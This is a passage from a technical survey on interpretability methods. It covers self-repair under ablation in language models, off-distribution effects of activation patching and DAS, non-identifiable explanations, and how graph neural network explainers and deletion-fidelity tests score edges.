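Language models contain many backup components. In self-repair, later components change their output after someone ablates an earlier one, which makes up for part of the loss. Wang and colleagues discovered this in GPT-2 Small while studying indirect object identification. When they ablated the three "name mover" attention heads, which copy the correct name to the output, other heads took over much of the copying. McGrath and colleagues later saw a similar response when they ablated whole layers of a larger model, and named it the Hydra effect.

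*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the original case, ablating all three name movers changes GPT-2 Small's 2.57-logit margin in favor of the correct name by only 0.28. Ablating them together with eight known backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the individual effects would suggest.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) defines self-repair as a gap between an attribution and an intervention. The attribution is an attention head's direct effect, the amount its output adds to the logit of the correct next token.

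self-repair = (change in the logit) − (change in the head's direct effect)

If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Both numbers are correct, since the first measures what the head contributed in the ordinary run and the second measures how much the logit falls without it.

Rushing and Nanda ablated attention heads in several families of models on ordinary text and found self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so the ablation improved the prediction. They attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to layer normalisation, because ablating a head can shrink the divisor used in normalisation. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, of which a head in the last layer contributes 0.5. If ablating the head shrinks the divisor by 2%, the remaining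 9.5 becomes about 9.69. The logit then falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has responded to the ablation.

### What causes self-repair

Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single explanation, but *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that it does. On this account, the compensating components are counterweights that always oppose an earlier component's signal. Ablating the earlier component removes the signal they were opposing, so they seem to repair the damage.

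They tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carry slightly more than half of the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues set these core neurons to different strengths λ. A strength of 1 is the neuron's normal value, −1 is its value on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between. They propose that a later component's contribution to the verdict follows a straight line:

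E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the core, and a negative γ marks a counterweight. For example, a component with own = 0.5 and γ = −1.5 contributes −1 in a normal run and 0.5 when λ is 0. Researchers running an ablation study would measure a gain of 1.5 and might call the component a backup, although it follows the same rule before and after the ablation.

Of the 81 later components that the core could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at two other strengths with a median error of 9% of each component's range.

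The λ scale also shows what can go wrong with zero ablation. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 5 on a true statement and 3 on the matching false one. Setting it to 0 puts the true statement at λ = −4 and the false statement at λ = 4. The ablation therefore reverses the signal for the true statement and quadruples it for the false one, when the experimenter meant to remove it from both.

The case for a single cause is incomplete. These results cover one task, and Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth, so counterweights may be less common elsewhere. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in indirect object identification to two heads that normally suppress the predicted name, which fits the idea of a counterweight. But it also reports that the backup heads use a qualitatively different mechanism. On the same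 task, Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads they could test follow their line, all seven as counterweights.

Training may also affect self-repair. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that self-repair for one head increased as a model was fine-tuned on indirect object identification. The paper suggests that dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, encourages more backup heads, but it does not test this.

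### Model size and hidden backups

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, compared self-repair across model sizes. They ablated the heads that retrieve the correct name in indirect object identification and split the result into parts:

H = D − R − B − N

D is the direct contribution of the ablated heads and H is the loss that reaches the output. R is the reduction in suppression from suppressing heads, B is the net change in all the other components, and N is the effect of the final normalisation. In GPT-2 XL, ablating ten heads led to 0.97 logits of repair, of which 0.32 came from R and 0.51 from B.

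They then compared six Pythia models after removing a direct contribution of 0.5 logits from each. The smallest, with 410 million parameters, recovered about 0.55 logits, slightly more than it had lost. The largest, with 12 billion, remained about 0.38 logits below its original level. One reason is that the suppressing heads normally subtract about 1.1 logits in the smallest model but only 0.2 in the largest, so the largest has less suppression to release. If this holds for other tasks, ablation underestimates a head's contribution more in small models, such as the GPT-2 Small used in many circuit studies.

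A backup can also be undetectable unless the test removes the main component. In the model f = a + b·(1 − a), for example, b is a backup for a. A third component, c, has no effect on f, and all three equal 1. Removing b changes nothing, and the gradient with respect to b is 1 − a = 0. Both results are the same for c. But if a is removed first, then f = b, so removing b reduces the output from 1 to 0, while removing c still changes nothing. Gong and colleagues prove that activations, gradients and single ablations in the intact model aren't always enough to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component.

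Their method ablates each candidate twice, once with the name movers present and once with them removed, and ranks candidates by how much the effect grows. This identified the eight backup heads with an AUROC of 0.94. Ordinary single ablation reached 0.60, and the best gradient score computed in the intact model, a version of AtP\*, reached 0.67. Comparing AtP\* scores with and without the name movers raised the AUROC to 0.938. Measuring under both conditions therefore mattered far more than using exact interventions. The drawback is that this method requires finding the main components before searching for their backups.

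### Activations the model never produces

An intervention can also push a model outside the range of states it normally reaches, much as marginal Shapley values combine inputs that never occur together. One common kind of patching replaces some coordinates of an activation with those from another. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that enough of these patches will produce a state outside the natural range, unless that range is a box with its sides along the axes. For example, suppose the model's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the disc.

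They also measured how far three widely used methods move activations from natural ones. The first adds the average difference between two groups of activations, the second replaces an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and the third, distributed alignment search (DAS), uses gradient descent to learn which directions of an activation to patch. In all three, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than two natural samples were from each other. Grant and colleagues stress that this doesn't make the methods' conclusions wrong.

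Some divergence is harmless because it doesn't affect later layers. If the next layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, adding a vector v with Wv = 0 to that input changes nothing downstream. Similarly, if later layers depend only on whether a variable is positive or negative, an unusual value with the right sign has the usual effect. But whether a divergence is harmless depends on the claim, since one that leaves a layer's output unchanged can still matter for a claim about individual neurons inside that layer.

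Divergence is harmful when it produces the expected behaviour through a mechanism that natural inputs don't use. Grant and colleagues construct a small network that gives an activation the label A if the sum of three ReLU units is positive. The third unit outputs zero on every natural example. Adding the average difference between the A and B activations to one of the B activations changes its label to A, with a score of 0.5 that comes entirely from the third unit. An experimenter who looked only at the label would think that this patch had supplied what normally produces the label A.

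To confirm that divergence was responsible, they move the patched activation to the nearest mixture of natural A activations, after which the label is no longer A. This check is weaker than it looks, because the mixture may itself be a state that the network never produces. Here the mixture is the midpoint between two natural A activations, and the network doesn't label it A, even though it labels both originals A.

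A patch can also work in every context tested and fail in others. In an extended version of the example, the patched network gives the intended label until another input rises above 0.75, then switches to a third class. The unpatched network doesn't switch at that level. Ruling out such failures would require testing every context, which is impossible for a language model.

The proposed remedy adds a penalty to DAS training. The penalty pulls each patched activation towards the average of natural activations that represent the values the patch is meant to produce. For example, if a patch should change a stored number from 3 to 5, the target is the average activation from real cases where the number is 5 and all other relevant values match. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter language model, small penalties reduced divergence without making the patches less accurate. On synthetic data, divergence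 fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and the learned directions worked better on classes left out of training.

Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller divergence can still activate a hidden pathway, and they have no general method for recognising the harmful cases. The penalty also works only for interventions with trainable parameters, so it can't improve an ordinary zero ablation. The obvious remedy there is to use a more realistic replacement value.

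### Deleting pixels and words

Deleting part of an input creates the same difficulty. Sundararajan and colleagues warned that a score may fall only because the altered pixels are unfamiliar. Deleting text can mislead in the opposite direction, by raising the model's confidence. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018), Feng and colleagues repeatedly removed the least important word from a question. One question asked what Tesla spent Astor's money on. When only the word "did" remained, the model still gave its original answer, and its confidence had risen from 0.78 to 0.91. The word passes a test of sufficiency, but it hardly explains how the model answers the full question.

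*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker et al., 2019) proposed a solution for images. Its test, ROAR (remove and retrain), replaces the pixels that an attribution method ranks highest with an average value in both the training and test images. It then trains a new network on the altered training images, so the altered test images are no longer off-distribution. If the attribution method found the informative pixels, accuracy should fall further than it does after removing random pixels.

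Random removal was a strong baseline. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, networks retrained with 90% of the pixels removed at random reached about 63% accuracy, against about 77% with complete images. Plain gradients and integrated gradients did no better than random rankings. Some methods that combine the gradients from many noisy copies of an image did much better.

The main objection to ROAR is that it tests a different model from the one the attributions explain. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data and the original model is f = x₁. A correct attribution gives all the credit to x₁. After x₁ is removed, the retrained model can use x₂ and lose no accuracy, so the correct attribution would look worthless under ROAR. ROAR measures the information about the label that the removed features contain and the remaining ones don't, which is a property of the data. The shape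 of the removed region can also reveal the label, much as same-video averages leaked information in the fly-vision model.

Including randomly masked inputs in the original training avoids both off-distribution inputs and the switch to another model, but it can't help with a model already trained without them.

### Patches that work through dormant pathways

DAS often learns a single direction within an activation and patches only that. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can succeed through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Their example is a network with three hidden units that returns its input unchanged:

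h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x, output = 2h₂ + h₃

The signal passes through h₃. The unit h₁ varies with the input but has no connection to the output, and h₂ is connected to the output but is always 0. Suppose someone patches the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, copying from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1. The two runs differ along this direction because of h₁, but the patch divides the difference equally between the two units. The hidden layer changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. Patching h₃ would have given the same output, so the patched direction appears to carry the signal, although the patch doesn't change h₃.

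Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small when they looked for the direction that represents which of two names comes first in a sentence. Patching a whole MLP in layer 8 moved the output 8% the wrong way, but patching one learned direction inside it moved the output 46.7% the right way. They then removed the part of this direction that can't affect the MLP's output. This should have made little difference if the direction normally carried the information, but the effect fell to 13.5%. For a learned direction in the residual stream, the same test reduced the effect only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

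Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the term "illusion". They argue that its definition also covers explanations that most people would find intuitive and desirable, and that the cases found in practice are artefacts of how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the patches. Makelov and colleagues concede part of this for their small network, where rotating the axes of the hidden layer makes the halfway direction the normal pathway and h₃ part of the dormant one. They think the objection is weaker for a real transformer, because the rotation would have to mix the activations of separate components.

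Later work suggests that the training objective is a large part of the problem. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that, to first order, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of patching all of it. One part can therefore exceed the whole only if the rest moves the output back. Let Δ be the change in the activation between two runs and w the gradient of the output. To first order, patching a direction d of length 1 has the effect

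(w · d)(Δ · d)

If Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), patching the whole activation has an effect of 1. Patching only along the direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.21, and patching only along the perpendicular direction has an effect of −0.21. If w = (0, 1), patching the whole activation has no effect, but patching along the halfway direction still has an effect of 0.5. Makelov and colleagues described this pattern.

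DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding larger effects and so favours these halfway directions. In one small model, on a film review task, the learned direction moved the output three times as far as switching the entire input did. Tanyel and Ayvaz then changed the objective to reward directions whose effect matches that of switching the entire input. This removed most of the excess across fourteen models.

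Their result supports Wu and colleagues on the importance of training. But it also supports the original warning, because the excess is real and patching the whole activation doesn't produce it. Anyone using DAS can easily run that comparison, since patching a whole activation requires no training. It will miss some cases, such as the three-unit network, where patching the entire hidden layer and patching the halfway direction both give 5.

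### Several explanations that pass the same tests

We can subject both directions in that network to three standard tests, starting from x = 5. Each cell gives the output.

| Direction | Patched with its value from x = 1 | Removed | Kept alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₃ | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Halfway between h₁ and h₂ | 1 | 0 | 5 |

Both directions appear necessary, sufficient and able to carry the new value, even though they are perpendicular. Statisticians call an answer "not identifiable" when the evidence fits several answers equally well.

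*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux et al., 2025) found that small networks trained on logical functions commonly had more than one explanation that fit. The networks were small enough to list all the candidate explanations and test each one. Several different circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Starting from an algorithm instead of a circuit didn't solve the problem, because several algorithms could match the same network and one algorithm could match different parts of the network's activations.

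Researchers can match even more algorithms to a network if they fit a flexible function to connect the algorithm to the activations. Sutter and colleagues, cited by Grant and colleagues, argue that under certain assumptions a sufficiently powerful nonlinear function can align any algorithm with a neural network. A successful intervention would then be weak evidence that the network itself implements the algorithm, because the fitted function could be doing much of the computation.

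Méloux and colleagues suggest that a unique explanation may be unnecessary if the aim is only to predict or control the model. Further tests can sometimes narrow the choice of explanations. For max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 1), "the output comes from x₁" and "the output comes from x₂" both pass the test of keeping only the named input, but the first fails at (0, 1) and the second at (1, 0). But in the three-unit network, the two directions give the same result in all three tests for every value of x, so no choice of input can separate them.

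## How explainers for graph neural networks rank edges

A graph neural network (GNN) makes predictions from a graph, such as a molecule with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, or papers linked by citations. Explainers for GNNs usually score the edges. In many GNNs, an edge also affects how much weight the other edges get, so two reasonable ways of removing the same edge can have different effects.

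### Message passing

Each layer of a GNN updates every node v with messages from its neighbours. Most designs follow roughly this pattern:

h′_v = φ( Σ over u of c_uv · W h_u )

Here h_u is the list of numbers that describes node u, W is a learned matrix, c_uv is the weight on the message from u to v, and φ is a function such as a ReLU. The sum covers v's neighbours and usually v itself. After L layers, a node's description can depend on everything within L steps of it.

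Three common designs differ mainly in the weights:

- GIN, the graph isomorphism network, gives every neighbour a weight of 1 and puts the sum through a small neural network.
- GCN, the graph convolutional network, uses c_uv = 1/√(d_u · d_v), where d is a node's number of edges, including one from the node to itself.
- GATv2, a graph attention network, calculates a score from h_u and h_v and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1.

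Suppose v has the value 0 and two neighbours, which have no other neighbours and have the values 6 and 2. Let W be 1, let φ return its input unchanged, and let GATv2 give equal weight to v and both neighbours. We can remove the first neighbour's edge by setting its message to zero (message suppression) or by deleting the edge from the graph and recalculating the weights (structural deletion).

| Network | Original output | Message suppressed | Edge deleted |
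|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| GCN | 3.27 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| GATv2 | 2.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

In the GCN, deleting the edge lowers d_v from 3 to 2, which raises the weight on the other neighbour's message. In GATv2, that neighbour's weight rises from ⅓ to ½. Suppressing the message doesn't change the neighbour's weight in either model, so it exaggerates the effect of deletion in this example.

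### Edge gradients

An edge gradient is the derivative of the output with respect to an edge weight ω, which multiplies the message sent along that edge and equals 1 in the original graph. It measures the effect of weakening the edge slightly rather than removing it. Edge integrated gradients averages that derivative as all the edge weights rise together from 0 to 1, so the network has to process graphs unlike any in its training data, such as one with every edge at 30% strength.

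Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models*, prove that a GCN with ReLUs is locally linear in the node features, but not in the edge weights if it has more than one graph layer, because the same edge weight appears in every layer. Suppose a network has two layers, and in each layer a node only sums its neighbours' messages. Node v has the value 3 and one neighbour, u, and the edge between them has the same weight ω in both directions. The value travels from v to u and back, so v's output is 3ω². At ω = 1, the gradient for the edge is 6, but removing the edge lowers the output by only 3.

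Integrated gradients gives the correct 3 here because there is only one edge. If the value has to pass through two different edges, integrated gradients splits the 3 between them, as it did for the product of two inputs, although removing either edge reduces the output by the full 3.

### GNNExplainer's soft mask

GNNExplainer, from Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, looks for a small subgraph G_S that has as much mutual information as possible with the prediction Y:

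MI(Y, G_S) = H(Y) − H(Y | G_S)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(Y) is constant for a trained network, so the best subgraph is the one that makes the network's prediction least uncertain.

There are too many subgraphs to try them all. GNNExplainer instead gives every edge a mask value ω between 0 and 1 and uses gradient descent to minimise

−log P(prediction | masked graph) + α · Σ ω + β · H(ω)

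The α term penalises large explanations, and the β term, which most software includes, pushes the mask values towards 0 or 1. The explainer ranks the edges by their final mask values and applies a threshold to get a subgraph.

Ying and colleagues interpret a mask value as the probability that the edge is present. But they run the network once on the average graph, with each edge at fractional strength, instead of on many random subgraphs. These two methods can give different results. Suppose the output is max(0, ω₁ + ω₂ − 1), where ω₁ and ω₂ are the strengths of two edges. If each edge is independently present half the time, the average output is ¼, because the output is 1 in the quarter of cases where both are present and 0 otherwise. With both edges at half strength, the output is 0. Ying and colleagues justify this shortcut by assuming convexity, which they acknowledge doesn't hold for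 neural networks, and they rely on experiments to show that it works anyway.

Even a mask value of exactly 0 may not be equivalent to removing the edge. In PyTorch Geometric, a widely used library, the mask multiplies each message after the layer has calculated its weights. A zero therefore suppresses the message without changing the weights, and the output in the GCN example would be 0.82 instead of 1.00.

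Wang and colleagues point out that, as another side effect, GNNExplainer's objective always pushes up the probability of the prediction, whatever it was originally. If the network gave a class a probability of 0.6, the objective favors a subgraph that gives 0.99 over one that reproduces the 0.6.

### PGExplainer and SubgraphX

GNNExplainer fits a new mask for every prediction. PGExplainer, which Luo and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains one small network to predict the masks for many graphs. This mask predictor takes the GNN's descriptions of an edge's two ends and returns a score s. During training, the mask value is

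ω = σ( (log ε − log(1 − ε) + s) / τ )

where σ squashes its input to between 0 and 1, ε is a random number between 0 and 1, and τ is a temperature. Lowering τ pushes the mask values closer to 0 or 1. The objective is otherwise much like GNNExplainer's.

PGExplainer perturbs graphs with random soft masks only during training. It ranks the edges of a new graph by predicting which ones a mask would keep, without perturbing the graph. The ranking can be wrong because masking an edge is a poor substitute for removing it, or because the predictor doesn't generalise to the new graph.

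SubgraphX, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2021, searches for a connected subgraph. It starts from the whole graph and removes one node at a time, using Monte Carlo tree search to decide which branches to explore. It scores each candidate subgraph with a Shapley value, treating the candidate as one player and the nearby nodes as the others. To calculate what the candidate adds, SubgraphX samples sets of nearby nodes and runs the GNN on each set with and without the candidate.

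Absent nodes stay in the graph with their features set to zero. This keeps the degrees unchanged, but a zeroed node can still relay messages between its neighbours in later layers. The Shapley score therefore averages over interventions on node features, even though the explanation is a subgraph. It is also slow to compute. Wang and colleagues left SubgraphX out of their comparison because, with default settings, it took more than 10 minutes per node on Cora, a citation network.

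### How gradients, occlusion and masks are related

*Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) begins with a GNN that has a single linear layer and sums its messages. The output is the sum of each edge's contribution. Removing an edge (occlusion) subtracts its contribution, and the edge gradient equals that contribution, so the two methods give identical scores.

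In this setting, GNNExplainer's mutual information is provably highest when the subgraph contains exactly the edges with positive contributions. If three edges contribute 5, 0.1 and −3, gradients and occlusion return those numbers, while the ideal mask is 1, 1 and 0. The mask correctly identifies the edges that raise the output, but it ranks the first two equally.

For deeper networks, an edge's best mask value is 1 if its gradient stays positive as the mask value goes from 0 to 1, and 0 if the gradient stays negative. The size penalty slightly raises the threshold for keeping an edge, which must now reduce the loss at a rate above α. An edge with no effect therefore ends up at 0, as do edges that count against the prediction. The entropy term has no effect at ½, the average starting mask value. After the first step, it speeds up movement in whichever direction that step took.

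He, Rafiey and colleagues compared GNNExplainer's edge masks with gradients on graphs of 2,000 nodes, of which 10 were red, 10 were blue and the rest grey. A one-layer network predicted whether a node had more red or blue neighbours. The masks had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with a simple rule that gives 1 to edges with a gradient above 0.001 and 0 to the others. The researchers also ran GNNExplainer for the opposite class, which found the evidence against the original prediction. Subtracting this second mask from the first gave a similarity of 0.974 with the raw gradients.

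In a four-layer network that predicted how many steps separate a node from the nearest infected one, GNNExplainer matched the positive gradients less closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.85. Cosine similarity can be high even for unrelated scores if none are negative. Random scores between 0 and 1 have a similarity of about 0.87 with a mask that keeps every edge, and about 0.61 with one that keeps half of them. How much agreement 0.85 indicates therefore depends on how many edges have positive gradients.

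He, Rafiey and colleagues also trained GCN, GAT and GIN networks with one to five layers on eight real datasets. In node classification, only a small percentage of edge gradients changed sign as the edge's weight went from 1 to 0, so the theorem's condition usually held. In graph classification, almost all of them did. They suggest that GNNExplainer's penalties still favour edges whose gradients are positive at weight 1, but the theorem doesn't cover these cases.

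Gradients and occlusion also agree in deeper linear networks if each edge has a separate weight in each layer. In the earlier example, 3ω² becomes 3ω₁ω₂. The gradient with respect to ω₁ is 3, and removing the edge from the first layer also lowers the output by 3. The contributions within any one layer add up to the output. In the experiments, layerwise gradients and layerwise occlusion remained very similar in networks with ReLUs.

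The agreement comes from scoring an edge in each layer separately rather than in the input graph as a whole. No graph has an edge in the model's first layer but not in its second, so a layerwise score doesn't measure what would happen if the edge were missing from the input. Layerwise scores are more useful for tracing paths. In the infection task, He, Rafiey and colleagues used an exact search for the highest-scoring path and recovered 99.1% of the true infection paths, compared with 91.1% for an earlier approximation called AMP-ave.

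These relationships do not make the rankings accurate. *Probing GNN Explainers* (Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju, 2022) compared predictions from full and masked graphs, for each node and for slightly altered copies of it. On nine real datasets, randomly chosen edges preserved the predictions about as well as edges chosen by established explainers, and sometimes better.

### Explainers that claim a causal basis

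Gem (Lin, Lan and Li, 2021) uses the economist Clive Granger's idea that one thing causes another if leaving it out makes predictions worse. Gem deletes one edge at a time and records how much the network's loss rises. The edges whose deletion raises the loss most form a target explanation, and a second network learns to generate such explanations for new graphs.

Granger's definition assumes that the data include every relevant variable. A GNN easily satisfies this because its only inputs are the graph and its features. The single-edge scores hardly need the assumption anyway, since deleting an edge from the input of a fixed network is an experiment. But the explanation as a whole assumes that the effects of deleting single edges are a good guide to the effects of deleting several together. If either of two edges is enough for the prediction, as in max(x₁, x₂), deleting one changes nothing,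 so Gem ranks both at the bottom. Gem doesn't delete any edges from a new graph, so there it also assumes that its generator has learned to imitate the deletions.

CF-GNNExplainer, by Lucic and colleagues (2022), searches for the fewest edges whose deletion flips the prediction. It learns a mask over the edges by gradient descent, but rounds it to zeros and ones and recalculates a GCN's node degrees before checking whether the prediction has changed. If it has, we know without any further causal assumption that deleting these edges flips this network's prediction on this graph. The claim that no smaller set would work is weaker, because gradient descent may miss one.

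When either of two edges is enough to produce a prediction, CF-GNNExplainer has to delete both to change it, whereas GNNExplainer can reduce its size penalty by keeping just one. Both answers are correct, the first about necessity and the second about sufficiency. CF-GNNExplainer returns a set of edges without a basis for ranking them, and it can't attribute a prediction to a missing edge because it only deletes edges.

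CF², by Tan and colleagues (2022), looks for edges that are both sufficient and necessary for a prediction. It learns a soft mask with two goals: the masked graph should give the original prediction, and the rest of the graph should give a different one. It also penalises large masks. Its causal claim depends on edges with fractional weights behaving like whole ones. One can test this by rounding the mask and running the network on both parts of the graph.

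Some methods fit a structural causal model, a set of equations that describe how each variable depends on its causes. CXGNN, by Behnam and Wang (2024), builds such a model around the nodes of a graph, fits it with neural networks, and calculates the effects of do( ) interventions to choose a subgraph. CXGNN intervenes in the fitted model, so its results apply to the GNN only if the assumed causal structure is right and the fitted equations respond to interventions as the GNN does. A model can fit the GNN's ordinary predictions well without meeting these conditions. Anyone who can run the GNN can make some of the same changes in the GNN itself and compare the results.

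### Networks that output their own explanation

A self-explainable GNN has an extractor that selects a subgraph R of the input graph G and a classifier that makes the prediction from R. The classifier can't use any edge outside R, which seems to guarantee that R is a faithful explanation.

Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, studied which subgraphs popular self-explainable GNNs learn to extract. These models are trained to minimize a combination of prediction error and a penalty on the edges the extractor keeps. If the network always predicts correctly and scores every edge 0 or 1, this objective is lowest exactly when the extracted subgraph R is the smallest subgraph that gets the same prediction as the input graph G. The researchers call such a subgraph a trivial explanation.

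Azzolin and colleagues then prove that a trivial explanation can have zero faithfulness, which they define as the harmonic mean of sufficiency and necessity and which is 0 if either of them is. For example, if the task is to say whether a graph contains any edges and the input is a triangle, a single edge is a trivial explanation, because the answer for that edge alone is still yes. But deleting that edge from the triangle leaves two others, so the answer doesn't change, and the explanation's necessity and faithfulness are both 0.

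The score of zero correctly shows that deleting the highlighted edge won't change the prediction. It is weaker evidence that the explanation is bad, because in this task the prediction changes only when all the edges are deleted. The whole graph gets the best faithfulness score, but it doesn't help a user decide which edges to look at.

A more serious problem is that two different classifiers can share all their trivial explanations. For example, one classifier outputs yes when the graph contains an edge, and another outputs yes when no node is isolated. For both, a single edge is a trivial explanation of a yes, and any single node is a trivial explanation of a no. If a graph has three nodes and only two are connected, the second classifier outputs no because the third node is isolated, but a trivial explanation may highlight one of the connected nodes instead.

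A stricter kind of explanation, a prime implicant, can distinguish the two classifiers. It is a minimal subgraph that preserves the prediction however much of the remaining graph we add back. For "no node is isolated" on the triangle, a prime implicant needs two edges, which together reach every node. With only one edge, adding back the third node without its edges would change the prediction.

Trivial explanations and prime implicants coincide when the network makes a positive prediction because it detected a particular pattern, such as a ring in a molecule, since adding more of the graph can't remove the pattern. Many benchmarks for graph explainers use such tasks, so good results there may not carry over to other tasks. Azzolin and colleagues expect their analysis to extend to many explainers for already trained networks, including GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, because these also look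 for a minimal subgraph.

Real self-explainable networks don't meet the theorem's ideal conditions. In *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (2023), Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues tested several on four datasets and found that their explanations were in many cases no more faithful than random subgraphs of the same size. On MUTAG, a dataset of chemical compounds, explanations from the model ProtGNN and the random subgraphs both had an unfaithfulness score of 0.00, the best possible score.

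Azzolin and colleagues suggest adding a simple linear rule to the network for properties that a subgraph expresses badly, such as the number of nodes of one colour. One such network was 100% accurate on a task that required a cycle and at least two red nodes. Its accuracy fell to 50% without the subgraph part and to 60% without the rule. These drops confirm that the network used both parts, which a highlighted subgraph could not have shown.

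### Scoring a graph network's internal connections

*MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) scores the connections between a GNN's neurons instead of the edges of the input graph. It applies edge attribution patching, with or without integrated gradients, to a pair of graphs that have the same nodes and edges but different features. A GNN uses the same neurons at every node, so each connection gets one score per node. MINAR averages these scores over nodes and graphs before taking the absolute value, so a connection can score near zero if its effects have opposite signs at different nodes.

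MINAR then builds a circuit from the highest-scoring connections, extending each one into a full path from input to output. This avoids the dead ends that can appear when a method keeps only the top-scoring connections.

The first test was a two-layer network trained to imitate the Bellman–Ford algorithm, which finds shortest distances from a source node. Each step of the algorithm updates a node's distance to

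d_v ← min over neighbours u of (d_u + w_uv)

where w_uv is the length of the edge. Earlier theory predicted that the sparsest solution needs 10 connections, and MINAR found a circuit of exactly 10 among the network's 18,240. The circuit alone had a test error of 0.0545, compared with 0.0578 for the full network. Removing it raised the error to more than 21,000.

This is strong evidence for the circuit but weak evidence for attribution patching, because ranking connections by the size of their weights also found an optimal circuit, without using gradients. The training penalised large weights, so probably few connections outside the circuit still had large ones. Only ranking by the gradient of the loss with respect to each weight did worse, and it needed just 12 connections.

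The circuit also shrank during training. After about 1,000 rounds, the full network performed well on new graphs, and a working circuit needed 73 connections. It needed 31 by round 2,000 and only the final 10 by round 3,000. In four more networks trained from different starting points, He and colleagues found circuits that did the same thing with different neurons.

They then trained a network to predict shortest distances and also whether each node is reachable from the source. An 11-connection circuit reproduced nearly all of its performance on both tasks. The reachability output turned out to be

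−0.2927 · h + 2.6463

where h is a neuron that carries the shortest distance. The network therefore says that a node is reachable if h is below about 9, instead of searching the graph separately. Its reachability accuracy on the test set was 100%, so testing had not revealed the shortcut. If h keeps growing with distance, the rule should fail for a reachable node that is far enough away.

The last test used one network, trained on seven graph algorithms, whose shared part had 99,712 connections. Attribution patching beat ranking by weight on most tasks, but the gradient of the loss with respect to each weight often beat attribution patching. The circuits for three algorithms that use edge lengths overlapped strongly. So did the circuits for depth-first search and two tasks usually solved with it (finding the nodes whose removal would disconnect the graph, and finding the edges whose removal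 would do so).

He and colleagues take the overlap as a sign that the network reuses components for related tasks. The evidence is less clear for the second group. The network's accuracy on depth-first search was only 71% on graphs like those used to find the circuits, and 36% on larger ones. The choice of contrasting graphs is also a problem for the two disconnection tasks, because only the nodes' position labels change, while the correct answers depend entirely on the graph's structure. The scores therefore show which connections respond to the position labels. He and colleagues note that one could change the graph's structure instead, but then the two graphs would no longer match edge for edge.

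## What deletion tests on graphs show

To check an edge ranking, researchers usually remove some edges and run the GNN again. Deletion fidelity is the change in output when the top-ranked edges go:

Fid+ = Φ(G) − Φ(G without the top-ranked edges)

G is the graph and Φ is the output under study, such as the logit of the predicted class. A large value suggests that the prediction needs those edges. The counterpart for sufficiency keeps the top-ranked edges and removes all the others:

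Fid− = Φ(G) − Φ(the top-ranked edges alone)

A Fid− near zero is good. If the logit is 5 on the full graph, 1 without the top ten edges and 4.5 with only those ten, Fid+ is 4 and Fid− is 0.5. Neither score requires a known right answer, so both can be calculated for any trained network. But both depend on how edge removal is defined and how the network behaves on graphs with missing edges.

### Two ways to remove an edge

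Structural deletion and message suppression gave different outputs for the GCN and GATv2 in the earlier example, and they can also move an output in opposite directions. Suppose a node averages the messages 3, 3 and 6 from its three neighbours, so its value is 4. Deleting the two edges that carry 3 leaves only the 6, so the value rises to 6. If we keep the edges but suppress their messages, the node averages 0, 0 and 6, and its value falls to 2.

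If this value is the output, the deletion fidelity of the same two edges is −2 under structural deletion and 2 under message suppression. Both numbers are correct. Structural deletion compares the node with one that has only the third neighbour, while message suppression measures how much of the 4 came through the two edges when the number of neighbours stays at three.

Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, prove that the two interventions always agree if every layer meets two conditions:

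- Extra messages of zero don't change the result when a node combines its messages. This is true of a sum but not of an average.
- The weight on each remaining message doesn't depend on which other edges exist.

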